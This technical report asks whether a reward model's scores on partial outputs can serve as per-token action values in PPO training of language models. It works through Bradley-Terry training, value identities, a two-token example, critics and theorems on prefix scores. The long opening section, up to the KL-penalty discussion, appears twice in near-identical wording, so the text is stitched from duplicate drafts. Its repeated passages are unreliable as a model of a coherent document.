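# Can a reward model's score on a partial output serve as the action value in language-model reinforcement learning?

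## Rewards, values and advantages when a language model writes token by token

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For language models, this stage usually comes last, after pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. The score often comes from a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and one answer may contain hundreds of them. The reward model gives the whole answer a single score, and the algorithm has to infer from it which tokens helped.

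A reader of Cameron Wolfe's *PPO for LLMs* (2025), a guide with pseudocode in the newsletter *Deep (Learning) Focus*, got stuck on the line that calls the reward model. The line returned one score per completion, but the reader had expected one per token, because PPO uses an advantage for each token and the advantage formula includes an action value, Q(s_t, a_t), that should change as the text grows. Why not run the reward model on the partial text after each token and use the score as that token's Q?

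Wolfe replied that language-model training usually works with one outcome reward per completion. With a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps of an answer, the same code would accept a reward for every token with almost no change. The reader took this as agreement that it would be "quite natural to just use the pretrained reward model" on partial text. But Wolfe was describing per-token rewards, which the algorithm adds up along the text, while the reader wanted values, which are forecasts of a reward still to come. A process reward model is also trained on labels for intermediate steps, which an ordinary reward model never gets.

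Still, it is sensible to consider using a reward model's scores on partial outputs as action values. Doing so would take almost no extra computation, since a reward model built on a left-to-right transformer already computes an internal state at every token, and its output layer can turn each state into a number in the same pass. Whether these numbers can serve as action values depends on what they mean.

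### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, a rule for what state comes next, and rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens generated before step t, together called the prefix. The action a_t is the next token. The policy π is the language model, which assigns a probability π(a | s) to every possible next token a after the prefix s. The next state s_{t+1} is the prefix with a_t appended. The episode ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

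Adding a token is deterministic. A language model that picks the word "door" always adds that word to its output, whereas a robot that pushes a door may find it locked. Yang and colleagues observe that all the randomness comes from the policy.

The rewards are sparse. Every token earns zero except the last, which earns the terminal reward R, the score of the finished text. Theorists often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, but language-model training normally sets γ = 1, so a reward three hundred tokens away counts in full. Nathan Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this is because training optimizes the completion as a whole. One could also treat the entire completion as a single action. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that with γ = 1 this gives the same objective as the token-level view.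 People use the token-level view because it lets them ask how much a single token contributed.

### Where the terminal reward comes from

To build a reward model, developers typically take a fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, then

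P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores three points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

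This loss depends only on the gap between the scores, as Lambert shows in the chapter *Reward Modeling*, so adding ten points to every answer's score does not change the loss. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, which matters for partial text, and developers can set it afterwards. For example, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, shifted their reward models so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average.

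The other property is that both answers in a pair are finished. *From r to Q* (2024) explicitly assumes that the two texts start from the same prompt and run to the end-of-sequence token. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* by Xiao and Zhu (2026) likewise describes the reward model as scoring fully generated output, with the score read off the last position. The loss therefore never includes the number that the output layer would give partway through an answer. This report calls that number the prefix score, f(s), without assuming what it means. The prefix score is the terminal reward by construction only when the text is finished.

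The terms "outcome reward model" and "reward" are both ambiguous. A model that scores complete outputs is often called an "outcome reward model", and this report's question is about models of this kind, trained on human preferences. But Lambert warns that some papers use the same name for a model trained at every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Such a model is already trained to forecast from partial text, so its success tells us little about whether a model trained to score complete outputs can do the same. Brown and colleagues call the reward model's outputs "preference scores" to distinguish them from rewards in the reinforcement learning sense.

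### Values, action values and advantages

Suppose the model has written part of an answer and some policy π will write the rest. The state value is the terminal reward to expect from here:

V(s_t) = E[R | prefix s_t, then π continues].

The action value is the terminal reward to expect if a particular token comes next and π takes over after that:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[R | prefix s_t, then token a_t, then π continues].

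The advantage, A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Since V(s_t) is the average of Q(s_t, a) over the policy's choices, the advantages at any prefix average to zero. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage.

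*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of a partial answer as how promising it is if somebody continues it to completion. This value depends on the continuation policy, meaning the model that writes the rest. A half-finished proof may have a high value if a strong model will finish it and almost none if a weak one will. In PPO, the continuation policy is the model being trained.

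The action value has a simple relation to the state value. In a general decision process the Bellman equation gives

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[r_t + γ V(s_{t+1})],

where r_t is the immediate reward and the average runs over the states that might follow. For a language model only one state can follow, so the average disappears, and this is the form in which Lambert and *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) write it for text. Before the end of the output r_t is zero, and γ is 1. What remains is

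Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}).

The action value Q of adding a token to a prefix equals the value of the longer prefix, and seeing why doesn't require the Bellman equation. Knowing the prefix and the added token is the same as knowing the longer prefix, so the expected reward is the same. The last token completes the output, so Q at that token equals the reward R.

The question therefore reduces to whether the reward model's score on the text including the new token, f(s_{t+1}), equals the state value of that text, V(s_{t+1}). The two are exactly equal at the final token. At earlier tokens, the score can serve as the action value only to the extent that it matches the state value.

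The same substitution turns the advantage into the difference between consecutive values, A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). When these differences are summed over a whole completion, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − V(s_0), where s_0 is the prompt alone. Each token's advantage is therefore its share of the difference between the completion's actual reward and the reward expected from the prompt.

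The identity holds only under certain conditions. If the model calls a search engine and the results enter the text, the next state is no longer certain, so the Bellman equation must again average over possible next states. If individual tokens carry rewards, the equation must include those too.

### A two-token example

In a simple example, a model writes two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is 1 or 2, and the model picks each option with probability 0.5. The terminal reward is 1 for A1, 0 for A2, and 0.6 for both B1 and B2.

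After A, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so V(A) = 0.5. After B, the reward is always 0.6, so V(B) = 0.6. By the identity, these are also the action values of the first token, Q(A) = 0.5 and Q(B) = 0.6. Before the first token is written, V = 0.55.

| Prefix | Token added | Q | V of the prefix | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | A | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| (empty) | B | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
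| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 or 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best output begins with A, but A is the worse first token under this policy because the policy chooses 1 after A only half the time. If it chose 1 with probability p, Q(A) would equal p, and A would be the better first token once p exceeded 0.6. Token 1 after A has an advantage of +0.5, so training raises p and therefore the true value of the prefix A. A frozen reward model returns the same f(A) throughout training, so it could match V(A) at one point and be wrong at another.

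### One PPO update, in order

An actual PPO run shows where the reward model is used and what already estimates the value of a partial output. Huang and colleagues documented their run in unusual detail while reproducing OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, and most of the settings below come from it.

The update begins when the current policy samples summaries of up to 53 tokens each for a batch of 512 posts. The software records each token's probability as the token is sampled.

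Then the reward model scores the finished texts. It produces a number at every position, but the code keeps only the one at the end-of-sequence token. If a summary hits the length limit without that token, the code ignores the reward model and assigns a flat −1. Huang and colleagues explain that training put the loss on the end-of-sequence token alone, so "Without an EOS token, the completion's reward is undefined." Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the same precaution because truncated answers are unlike the text the reward model was trained on, which makes its scores unpredictable. A truncated answer is a prefix, so these practitioners discard the score in the one place where the standard pipeline would naturally produce a prefix score. This precaution doesn't measure how bad the scores are, and the flat penalty also teaches the model to be brief,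 but the practice does put some burden of proof on anyone who uses a prefix score as the action value.

Next come the KL penalties. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and PPO uses it to stop the policy from drifting too far from a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives the resulting reward for each token, which in the present notation is

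r_t = R · 1[a_t ends the output] − β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

The bracket equals 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else, and π is the policy that generated the sample. With β = 0.05, if the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty for that token is about 0.035. The terminal reward is usually much larger, and was 4.5 in one completion that Huang and colleagues logged.

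I suspect this array of rewards is the source of a good deal of confusion.

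## Rewards, values and advantages when a language model writes token by token

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output is scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For language models, this stage usually comes last, after pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. The score often comes from a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and one answer may contain hundreds of them. The reward model gives the whole answer a single score, from which the algorithm must estimate which tokens helped.

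*PPO for LLMs* (2025), a guide by Cameron Wolfe in the newsletter *Deep (Learning) Focus*, includes pseudocode with a line that calls the reward model and returns one score per completion. That line confused a reader, who had expected one score per token because PPO judges each token by its advantage, and the formula for the advantage contains an action value, Q(s_t, a_t), that should change as the text grows. This raises the question of whether the reward model could score the growing text after each token, with each score used as the Q of the token just added.

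Wolfe replied that language-model training usually uses one outcome reward per completion. With a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps of an answer, the same code would accept a reward for every token almost unchanged. The reader took this as agreement that it would be "quite natural to just use the pretrained reward model" on partial text. But the per-token numbers in Wolfe's reply were rewards, which the algorithm adds up along the text, while the reader wanted values, which are forecasts of a reward still to come. A process reward model is also trained on labels for intermediate steps, which an ordinary reward model never gets.

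Still, using the reward model's score on a partial output as the action value is a sensible idea. It would take almost no extra computation, because a reward model built on a left-to-right transformer already computes an internal state at every token, and its output layer can turn each state into a score in the same pass. Whether the idea works depends on what the score on a partial output means.

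### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes its problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, a rule for what state comes next, and rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe text generation in these terms in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state s_t is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated before step t. The action a_t is the next token. The policy π is the language model, which assigns a probability π(a | s) to every next token a after the prefix s. The next state s_{t+1} is the old prefix with a_t added to the end. The episode stops when the model writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

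Adding a token is deterministic because the token the model picks is always the one added to the text. A robot's action can have an uncertain result, such as when it pushes a door that may be locked. Yang and colleagues observe that all the randomness in text generation comes from the policy's choice of tokens.

The rewards are sparse. Every token earns zero except the last, which earns the terminal reward R, the score of the finished text. Theorists often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, but language-model training normally sets γ = 1, so a reward three hundred tokens away counts in full. Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that this is because training optimizes the completion as a whole. One could also treat the entire completion as a single action, which Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*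 is equivalent to the token-level view when γ = 1. The token-level view is useful because it lets people ask how much a single token contributed.

### Where the terminal reward comes from

To build a reward model, developers typically take a fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, then

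P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. With a gap of three points, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

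Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert shows in the chapter *Reward Modeling*. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, so developers can choose the zero point afterwards. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) shifted their reward models' scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Both answers in a pair are also finished texts. *From r to Q* (2024) explicitly assumes that they start from the same prompt and run to the end-of-sequence token. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* by Xiao and Zhu (2026) also describes the reward model as scoring fully generated output, with the score taken at the last position. The loss therefore never directly depends on the number that the output layer would give partway through an answer. This report calls that number the prefix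 score, f(s), without implying anything about what it means. f is the terminal reward by construction only when the text is finished.

Two terms in this area are easy to misread. A model that scores complete outputs is often called an "outcome reward model", and this report's question is about models of this kind, which usually learn from human preferences. But Lambert warns that some papers use the same name for a model that learns at every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Such a model already makes forecasts from partial text, so its success is weak evidence about models that score complete outputs. "Reward" is also ambiguous, and Brown and colleagues call the reward model's outputs "preference scores" to avoid confusion with rewards in the reinforcement learning sense.

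### Values, action values and advantages

Suppose the model has written part of an answer and some policy π will write the rest. The state value is the terminal reward to expect from here:

V(s_t) = E[R | prefix s_t, then π continues].

The action value is the terminal reward to expect if a particular token comes next and π takes over after that:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[R | prefix s_t, then token a_t, then π continues].

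The advantage, A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), measures how much better the token a_t is than the policy's average choice at that point. Since V(s_t) is the average of Q(s_t, a) over the policy's choices, the advantages at any prefix average to zero over those choices. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage.

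*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of a partial answer as how promising it is if somebody continues it to completion. This value depends on who continues it. A half-finished proof may have a high value if a strong model will finish it and almost none if a weak one will. A prefix therefore has a definite value only for a given continuation policy, which in PPO is the model being trained.

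The action value has a simple relation to the state value. In a general decision process the Bellman equation gives

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[r_t + γ V(s_{t+1})],

where r_t is the immediate reward and the average runs over the states that might follow. For a language model only one state can follow, so the average disappears, and this is the form in which Lambert and *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) write it for text. Before the end of the output r_t is zero, and γ is 1. What remains is

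Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}).

This follows even without the Bellman equation. Knowing a prefix and the token added to it is the same as knowing the longer prefix, so the expected reward is the same in both cases. The last token completes the output, so Q at that token equals the reward R.

The question therefore reduces to whether f(s_{t+1}), the reward model's score on the text including the new token, equals V(s_{t+1}), the correct action value. The two are equal at the final token. At earlier tokens, the score can serve as the action value only to the extent that it matches the state value of the partial text.

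The same substitution turns the advantage into the difference between neighboring values, A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Over a whole completion, these differences sum to R − V(s_0), where s_0 is the prompt alone, because the intermediate values cancel. Each token's advantage is therefore its contribution to the gap between the reward the completion received and the reward expected from the prompt.

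The identity doesn't always hold. If the model calls a search engine and the results enter the text, the next state is uncertain, so the Bellman equation must again average over possible next states. If individual tokens carry rewards, the equation must include those too.

### A two-token example

A model writes two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is 1 or 2, and the model picks each option with probability 0.5. The terminal reward is 1 for A1, 0 for A2, and 0.6 for both B1 and B2.

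After A, the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so V(A) = 0.5. After B, the reward is always 0.6, so V(B) = 0.6. By the identity, these are also the action values of the first token, Q(A) = 0.5 and Q(B) = 0.6. Before the model has written anything, V = 0.55.

| Prefix | Token added | Q | V of the prefix | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | A | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| (empty) | B | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
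| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 or 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best output begins with A, but A is the worse first token under the current policy, which chooses 1 after A only half the time. If the policy chose 1 after A with probability p, Q(A) would equal p, and A would be better than B once p exceeded 0.6. Training raises p because token 1 after A has an advantage of +0.5, so the true value of the prefix A rises as the model learns. A frozen reward model always gives A the same score, f(A), which could therefore match V(A) at one point in training and be wrong at another.

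### One PPO update, in order

Huang and colleagues documented their PPO runs in unusual detail while reproducing OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, so it is easy to see where the reward model is used. The settings below are from their runs.

To begin the update, the current policy generates summaries of up to 53 tokens for a batch of 512 posts, and the software records each token's probability.

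Then the reward model scores the finished texts. It produces a number at every position, but the code keeps only the one at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. If a summary hits the length limit without that token, the code assigns a flat −1 instead. Huang and colleagues explain that reward-model training put the loss on the EOS token alone, so "Without an EOS token, the completion's reward is undefined." Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the same precaution because truncated answers are unlike the text the reward model was trained on, which makes its scores unpredictable. Truncated answers are prefixes, so these practitioners discard the score in the one place where the standard pipeline would naturally give a prefix one. This precaution doesn't measure how bad the scores are, and the flat penalty also teaches the model to be brief, but it does put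 some burden on anyone using prefix scores as action values to show that they are reliable.

Next come the KL penalties. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and PPO uses it to stop the policy from drifting too far from a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives the resulting reward for each token, which in the present notation is

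r_t = R · 1[a_t ends the output] − β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

The bracketed term is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, and π is the policy that generated the sample. With β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.035 for a token that has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model. The terminal reward is usually much larger; in one completion that Huang and colleagues logged, it was 4.5.

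As *Back to Basics* (2024) explains, only the last entry in this array of rewards contains anything from the reward model, and the others are pure KL penalty. Because the array has an entry for every token, it looks as though the reward model judged every token, which probably causes much of the confusion. The penalties also add a term to the identity. Q(s_t, a_t) becomes the token's own penalty, with its minus sign, plus V(s_{t+1}). V now includes the penalties on future tokens, which a prefix score does not account for.

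The algorithm now gets state values from the critic, a network that estimates V(s_t) for each prefix. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes V(s_t) as an estimate of the expected value of incomplete responses under the active policy. The critic typically has the same architecture as the reward model, except that its output layer applies at any token of the response. After each batch, training moves the critic's estimates toward the observed returns.

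According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard practice since InstructGPT has been to initialize the critic with the reward model's weights. At the first update, the critic's estimates are therefore prefix scores, and Huang and colleagues note that the two look identical at that point. PPO in its usual form thus already uses prefix scores as values, but only as a first guess that it corrects during the rest of training. If prefix scores were already good state values, the critic would have little left to learn beyond the KL penalties and the changes in the policy.

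Huang, Wang and colleagues think this correction is wasted effort for a different reason. The reward model is fixed and no new human judgments arrive, so in their view a critic adds no information beyond the preference data. But they also say that rewards and values are not identical. They propose training a value model on the same data from the start, which differs from scoring partial outputs with an ordinary reward model.

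The code then computes the advantages from the rewards and the critic's estimates. No network outputs Q, so the code has to estimate it. One estimate is the observed return, which is the sum of the rewards from token t to the end. Subtracting V(s_t) from it gives the advantage. This method carries a single terminal reward back to the early tokens, which Xiao and Zhu give as one reason such sparse rewards work. The other estimate looks one step ahead and gives an advantage of r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). PPO normally blends the two with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), whose parameter λ, here 0.95, sets the mix.

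The choice matters a lot in the two-token example. If the model writes A1, the critic is perfect and the KL penalties are zero, the observed return gives token A an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.55 = +0.45. The one-step formula gives 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, which is the true advantage. If the model had written A2, the observed return would have given −0.55. The two cases average to −0.05, so the observed return is correct on average, but each single sample is off by 0.5. With an accurate value for the prefix A, one sample is enough to get the true advantage, and a prefix score would have to provide that value.

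Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy, raising or lowering each token's probability according to its advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probability outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. The code updates the critic separately, alongside the policy, and goes over the batch four times before starting the next one.

### Doing without a critic

Leave-one-out methods sample several completions of the same prompt and compute each one's advantage as its terminal reward minus the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead subtracts the whole group's average reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both approaches assign the same advantage to every token in a completion and do not train a critic.

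According to Wolfe, critic-free methods became popular partly because PPO's per-token machinery looks needlessly complicated when there is only one outcome reward. Yang and colleagues find that these methods now dominate practice. However, they cannot distinguish good tokens from bad ones within the same answer. If A1 does well, A gets as much credit as 1, even though A was a slightly worse choice and 1 was entirely responsible for the good result. A prefix score that really was a state value would separate the two without a critic, which is a large part of the shortcut's appeal.

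## Mathematical argument: what training on complete outputs says about partial ones

A prefix score can replace the critic only if it matches the state value of the partial text. An ordinary reward model learns only from complete outputs, and Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this training places no constraint on the scores of partial outputs, however well the model scores complete ones. The paper is about decoding, where a reward model guides a frozen language model's choice of each token, but the proof concerns only the reward model, so it applies equally to reinforcement learning.

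### Why the loss leaves prefix scores open

Their Theorem 1 is about a reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on complete outputs. Such a model may give any real number to any partial output. The proof can be put in four steps:

1. Take a reward model r that minimizes the loss.
2. Define a second model r′ that gives every complete output the same score as r and gives every prefix whatever number you like. This is always possible, because a complete output ends with an end-of-sequence token and a prefix doesn't, so no text is both.
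3. The loss depends only on the scores of complete outputs, and the two models agree on all of those.
4. Therefore r′ has the same loss as r and is also a minimizer. More preference data of the same kind cannot separate them.

Rashid and colleagues reach the result by counting equations. They split the score of a text into one term per token. In the two-token example, where A1 has reward 1, A2 has reward 0, and B1 and B2 both have reward 0.6, there are six terms: one for A, one for B, and one for each second token after each first token. The four complete outputs give only four equations, so two terms are free. Suppose A's term is 7. Then the term for 1 after A must be −6 and the term for 2 after A must be −7, so that the totals are 1 and 0. The prefix score of A is then 7, although no output that begins with A has a reward above 1.

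If a reward model receives texts without an end-of-sequence token, "Yes" can be both a complete answer and the beginning of a longer one. The training data then constrain the score of "Yes", but only as a complete answer.

Rashid and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a model returns 0 at every token until the last, where it returns the full reward. This model is perfect by the Bradley-Terry loss, but it is useless as a source of action values because it gives A and B the same score and offers no guidance about any token before the last. Its outputs are still the correct per-token *rewards* when there is no KL penalty.

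*From r to Q* contains a related result about rewards. If Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero on finished texts, adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each token's reward doesn't change how complete answers to the same prompt compare. This is because the added terms sum to −Φ(s_0) over a whole answer, which depends only on the prompt. By a 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, the optimal policy also stays the same.

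An algorithm that sums token rewards to the end of the text can tolerate the arbitrary score of 7 for A, because the next token's reward of −6 or −7 always offsets it. But if an algorithm treats 7 as the value of A, it never counts that next reward and will strongly favor A for no reason.

A similar problem affects implicit reward models, which have no separate output layer for the score. They define the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of its probability under a trained model divided by its probability under a reference model. This reward is a sum of one term per token, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum, so many ways of dividing the credit among tokens fit the same outcomes. Here the ambiguity comes from limited data. Because a language model's next-token probabilities must add up to one, comparisons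 covering every possible answer would determine the token terms, but real datasets contain only a handful of answers per prompt.

### What the theorem leaves out

The word "may" in Theorem 1 is important because the model r′ in the proof is in effect a lookup table. Real reward models are neural networks that use the same weights at every position and generalize from their training texts to others.

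Some of this generalization plausibly extends to prefixes. In a left-to-right transformer, the score at the last token draws on internal states computed at earlier tokens, so those states probably carry information about how good the answer is so far. The output layer may still fail to use that information at an earlier position, since training never required it to. Preference data also include short answers, and a short finished answer can closely resemble the start of a long one.

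*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model's scores on partial and finished answers to 50 prompts and found that the correlation rose steadily as the partial answers grew longer. This would be unlikely if the partial scores were arbitrary. But the correlation was measured across prompts, so part of it may come from some prompts getting better answers than others. Those differences don't help in choosing between two tokens after the same prefix.

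Theorem 1 therefore shows that the loss doesn't guarantee meaningful prefix scores, not that every prefix score is meaningless. Rashid and colleagues claim more than they proved when they write in their abstract that full-sequence reward models are "not compatible with scoring partial sequences". Experiments are needed to determine how badly real models score prefixes.

I don't think generalization alone justifies using a reward model's score on a partial output as the action value. A network can extend its scores from finished texts to prefixes in several sensible ways, and these rank the possible next tokens differently.

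### What a prefix score could mean

Each reading in the table below equals the terminal reward on complete outputs, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, so all the readings give the same Bradley-Terry loss. The numbers come from the two-token example, where the model chooses each token with probability 0.5 unless the table gives a different probability.

| Meaning of the prefix score | A | B | Better first token |
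|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the fragment if the text stopped there | not defined | not defined | not defined |
| Expected final reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Expected final reward if 1 follows A with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Reward of the best completion | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| KL-regularized soft value, β = 1 | 0.620 | 0.600 | A |
| Log-odds of winning a comparison | −0.094 relative to B | 0 | B |

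Only the expected final reward is the action value in PPO without a KL penalty. It is higher for B under the uniform policy, but the reward of the best completion and the soft value at β = 1 are both lower for B.

The score may rate the fragment as if it were a finished output. This reading is closest to what the reward model learned to do, especially if the software adds an end-of-sequence token before scoring. The example has no numbers for this reading because its rewards cover only two-token outputs. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model has written "Many people assume it is Sydney, but". This is a fine beginning but would be a terrible finished answer. Such scores would probably penalize most prefixes for being incomplete and then reward whichever token happened to finish a sentence.

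Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues that a reward model's output at each token should be the expected final reward, and adds loss terms to train it to be so. Despite the title, Nikulkov does not think ordinary reward models already behave this way. Nikulkov also cautions that the expected reward after continuation differs from "intrinsic prefix quality". For example, a clumsy opening has a higher value than an elegant one if the model reliably recovers from the clumsy opening but usually ruins the elegant one.

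*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) favors scoring a prefix by the reward of its best completion. In its example, the language model completes one prefix in two equally likely ways, with rewards of 6 and −6, while a second prefix always leads to a reward of 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so scoring by expected reward ranks the second prefix higher even though the first can lead to the best answer. Expected reward also depends on the language model, and the paper argues that it makes no sense to use such a value to improve that same model.

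The objection has some force for decoding, where a search might find the answer worth 6, but much less for PPO. A policy gradient measures how the current policy's expected reward changes when its probabilities change, so it requires that policy's action values. In the two-token example, the best-completion reading would push the model toward A while A still has a lower average reward than B. This might increase reward later, once the model has learned to write 1 after A, but it is a different algorithm from PPO. In long texts, the best completion's score may also barely differ from one early token to another, because a good enough writer can rescue almost any opening, if only by admitting the mistake and starting again.

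**The KL-regularized soft value.** This quantity lies between the average and the best completion. It is

V_soft(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)],

where the average runs over completions written by the reference model. Brown and colleagues and *From r to Q* both derive the one-token version of this formula, and applying it repeatedly to the end of the text gives the version here. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the value of A is log((e¹ + e⁰)/2) = 0.620. B always earns 0.6, so its soft value is also 0.6.

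The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, and β controls how much. With a very large β, the soft value approaches the average reward, which is 0.5 for A. With β = 0.05, the soft value for A is 0.965, close to the reward of its best completion. The ranking of A and B switches at a β of about 1.2. A reward model's training doesn't depend on the β that someone later chooses for reinforcement learning, so its prefix scores could match the soft value for one β and rank the tokens wrongly for another.

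A partial output's score can be read as the log-odds of winning a comparison. This reading comes from the remedy that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and train the reward model to prefer the beginning of the winning answer. The labels come from people's comparisons of the full answers, since nobody compared the beginnings. In their decoding tests, this model worked better than one trained only on full answers.

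Their Lemma 2 describes what such a model learns. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes p₁ and p₂ satisfy

σ(f(p₁) − f(p₂)) = P(the full answer from p₁ beats the full answer from p₂).

In the example, A1 beats an answer starting with B with probability σ(1 − 0.6) = 0.599, and A2 beats it with probability σ(0 − 0.6) = 0.354. The average is 0.477, which gives log-odds of −0.094, close to the −0.1 difference between the expected rewards of A and B.

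The agreement depends on the rewards being small. If all the rewards are ten times larger, the difference in expected reward grows to −1, but the log-odds shrink to −0.031. A1 now wins almost every time and A2 loses almost every time, so A wins about half its comparisons, and the size of the wins and losses hardly affects the log-odds. The expected rewards and the log-odds can even rank the tokens differently. With the larger rewards, if the model writes 1 after A with probability 0.55, A has an expected reward of 5.5 against 6 for B, yet its log-odds are +0.165 because it wins more often than it loses.

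Lemma 2 also needs a condition that its proof omits: one score per prefix must be able to reproduce the log-odds of every pair. If we return to the original rewards and add a third first token, C, that always leads to a reward of 0, the log-odds are 0.471 for A against C and 0.6 for B against C. A must then score 0.129 less than B, but the direct comparison between A and B requires a gap of 0.094. No set of scores satisfies all three, however flexible the network is, so training can only produce a compromise. The lemma is exact when there are only two prefixes, and otherwise usually an approximation.

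### The value depends on who writes the rest

Even if a reward model's prefix scores were expected rewards, they could serve as action values only if the expectation were taken under the right continuation policy. When the probability of 1 after A rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the advantage of A goes from −0.05 to +0.1, so the correct update changes from making A less likely to making it more likely, even though the text and the rewards are the same.

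Researchers have used different policies to complete partial answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines the value of a partial answer as the expected reward when the frozen base model writes the rest. This suits decoding, where the base model doesn't change. During reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so Gao and colleagues train a model to predict success from each partial answer and keep updating that predictor on recent samples.

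In Lemma 2, the continuations come from the preference dataset, so the model can score the opening of the best answer below the opening of a worse one. Rashid and colleagues (2025) give an example with three comparisons. The best answer beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad ones. The best answer and the two bad ones share an opening, which therefore wins one comparison out of three, and the model learns to score it 0.69 below the mediocre answer's opening. With fewer bad answers in the dataset, the ranking could have been different.

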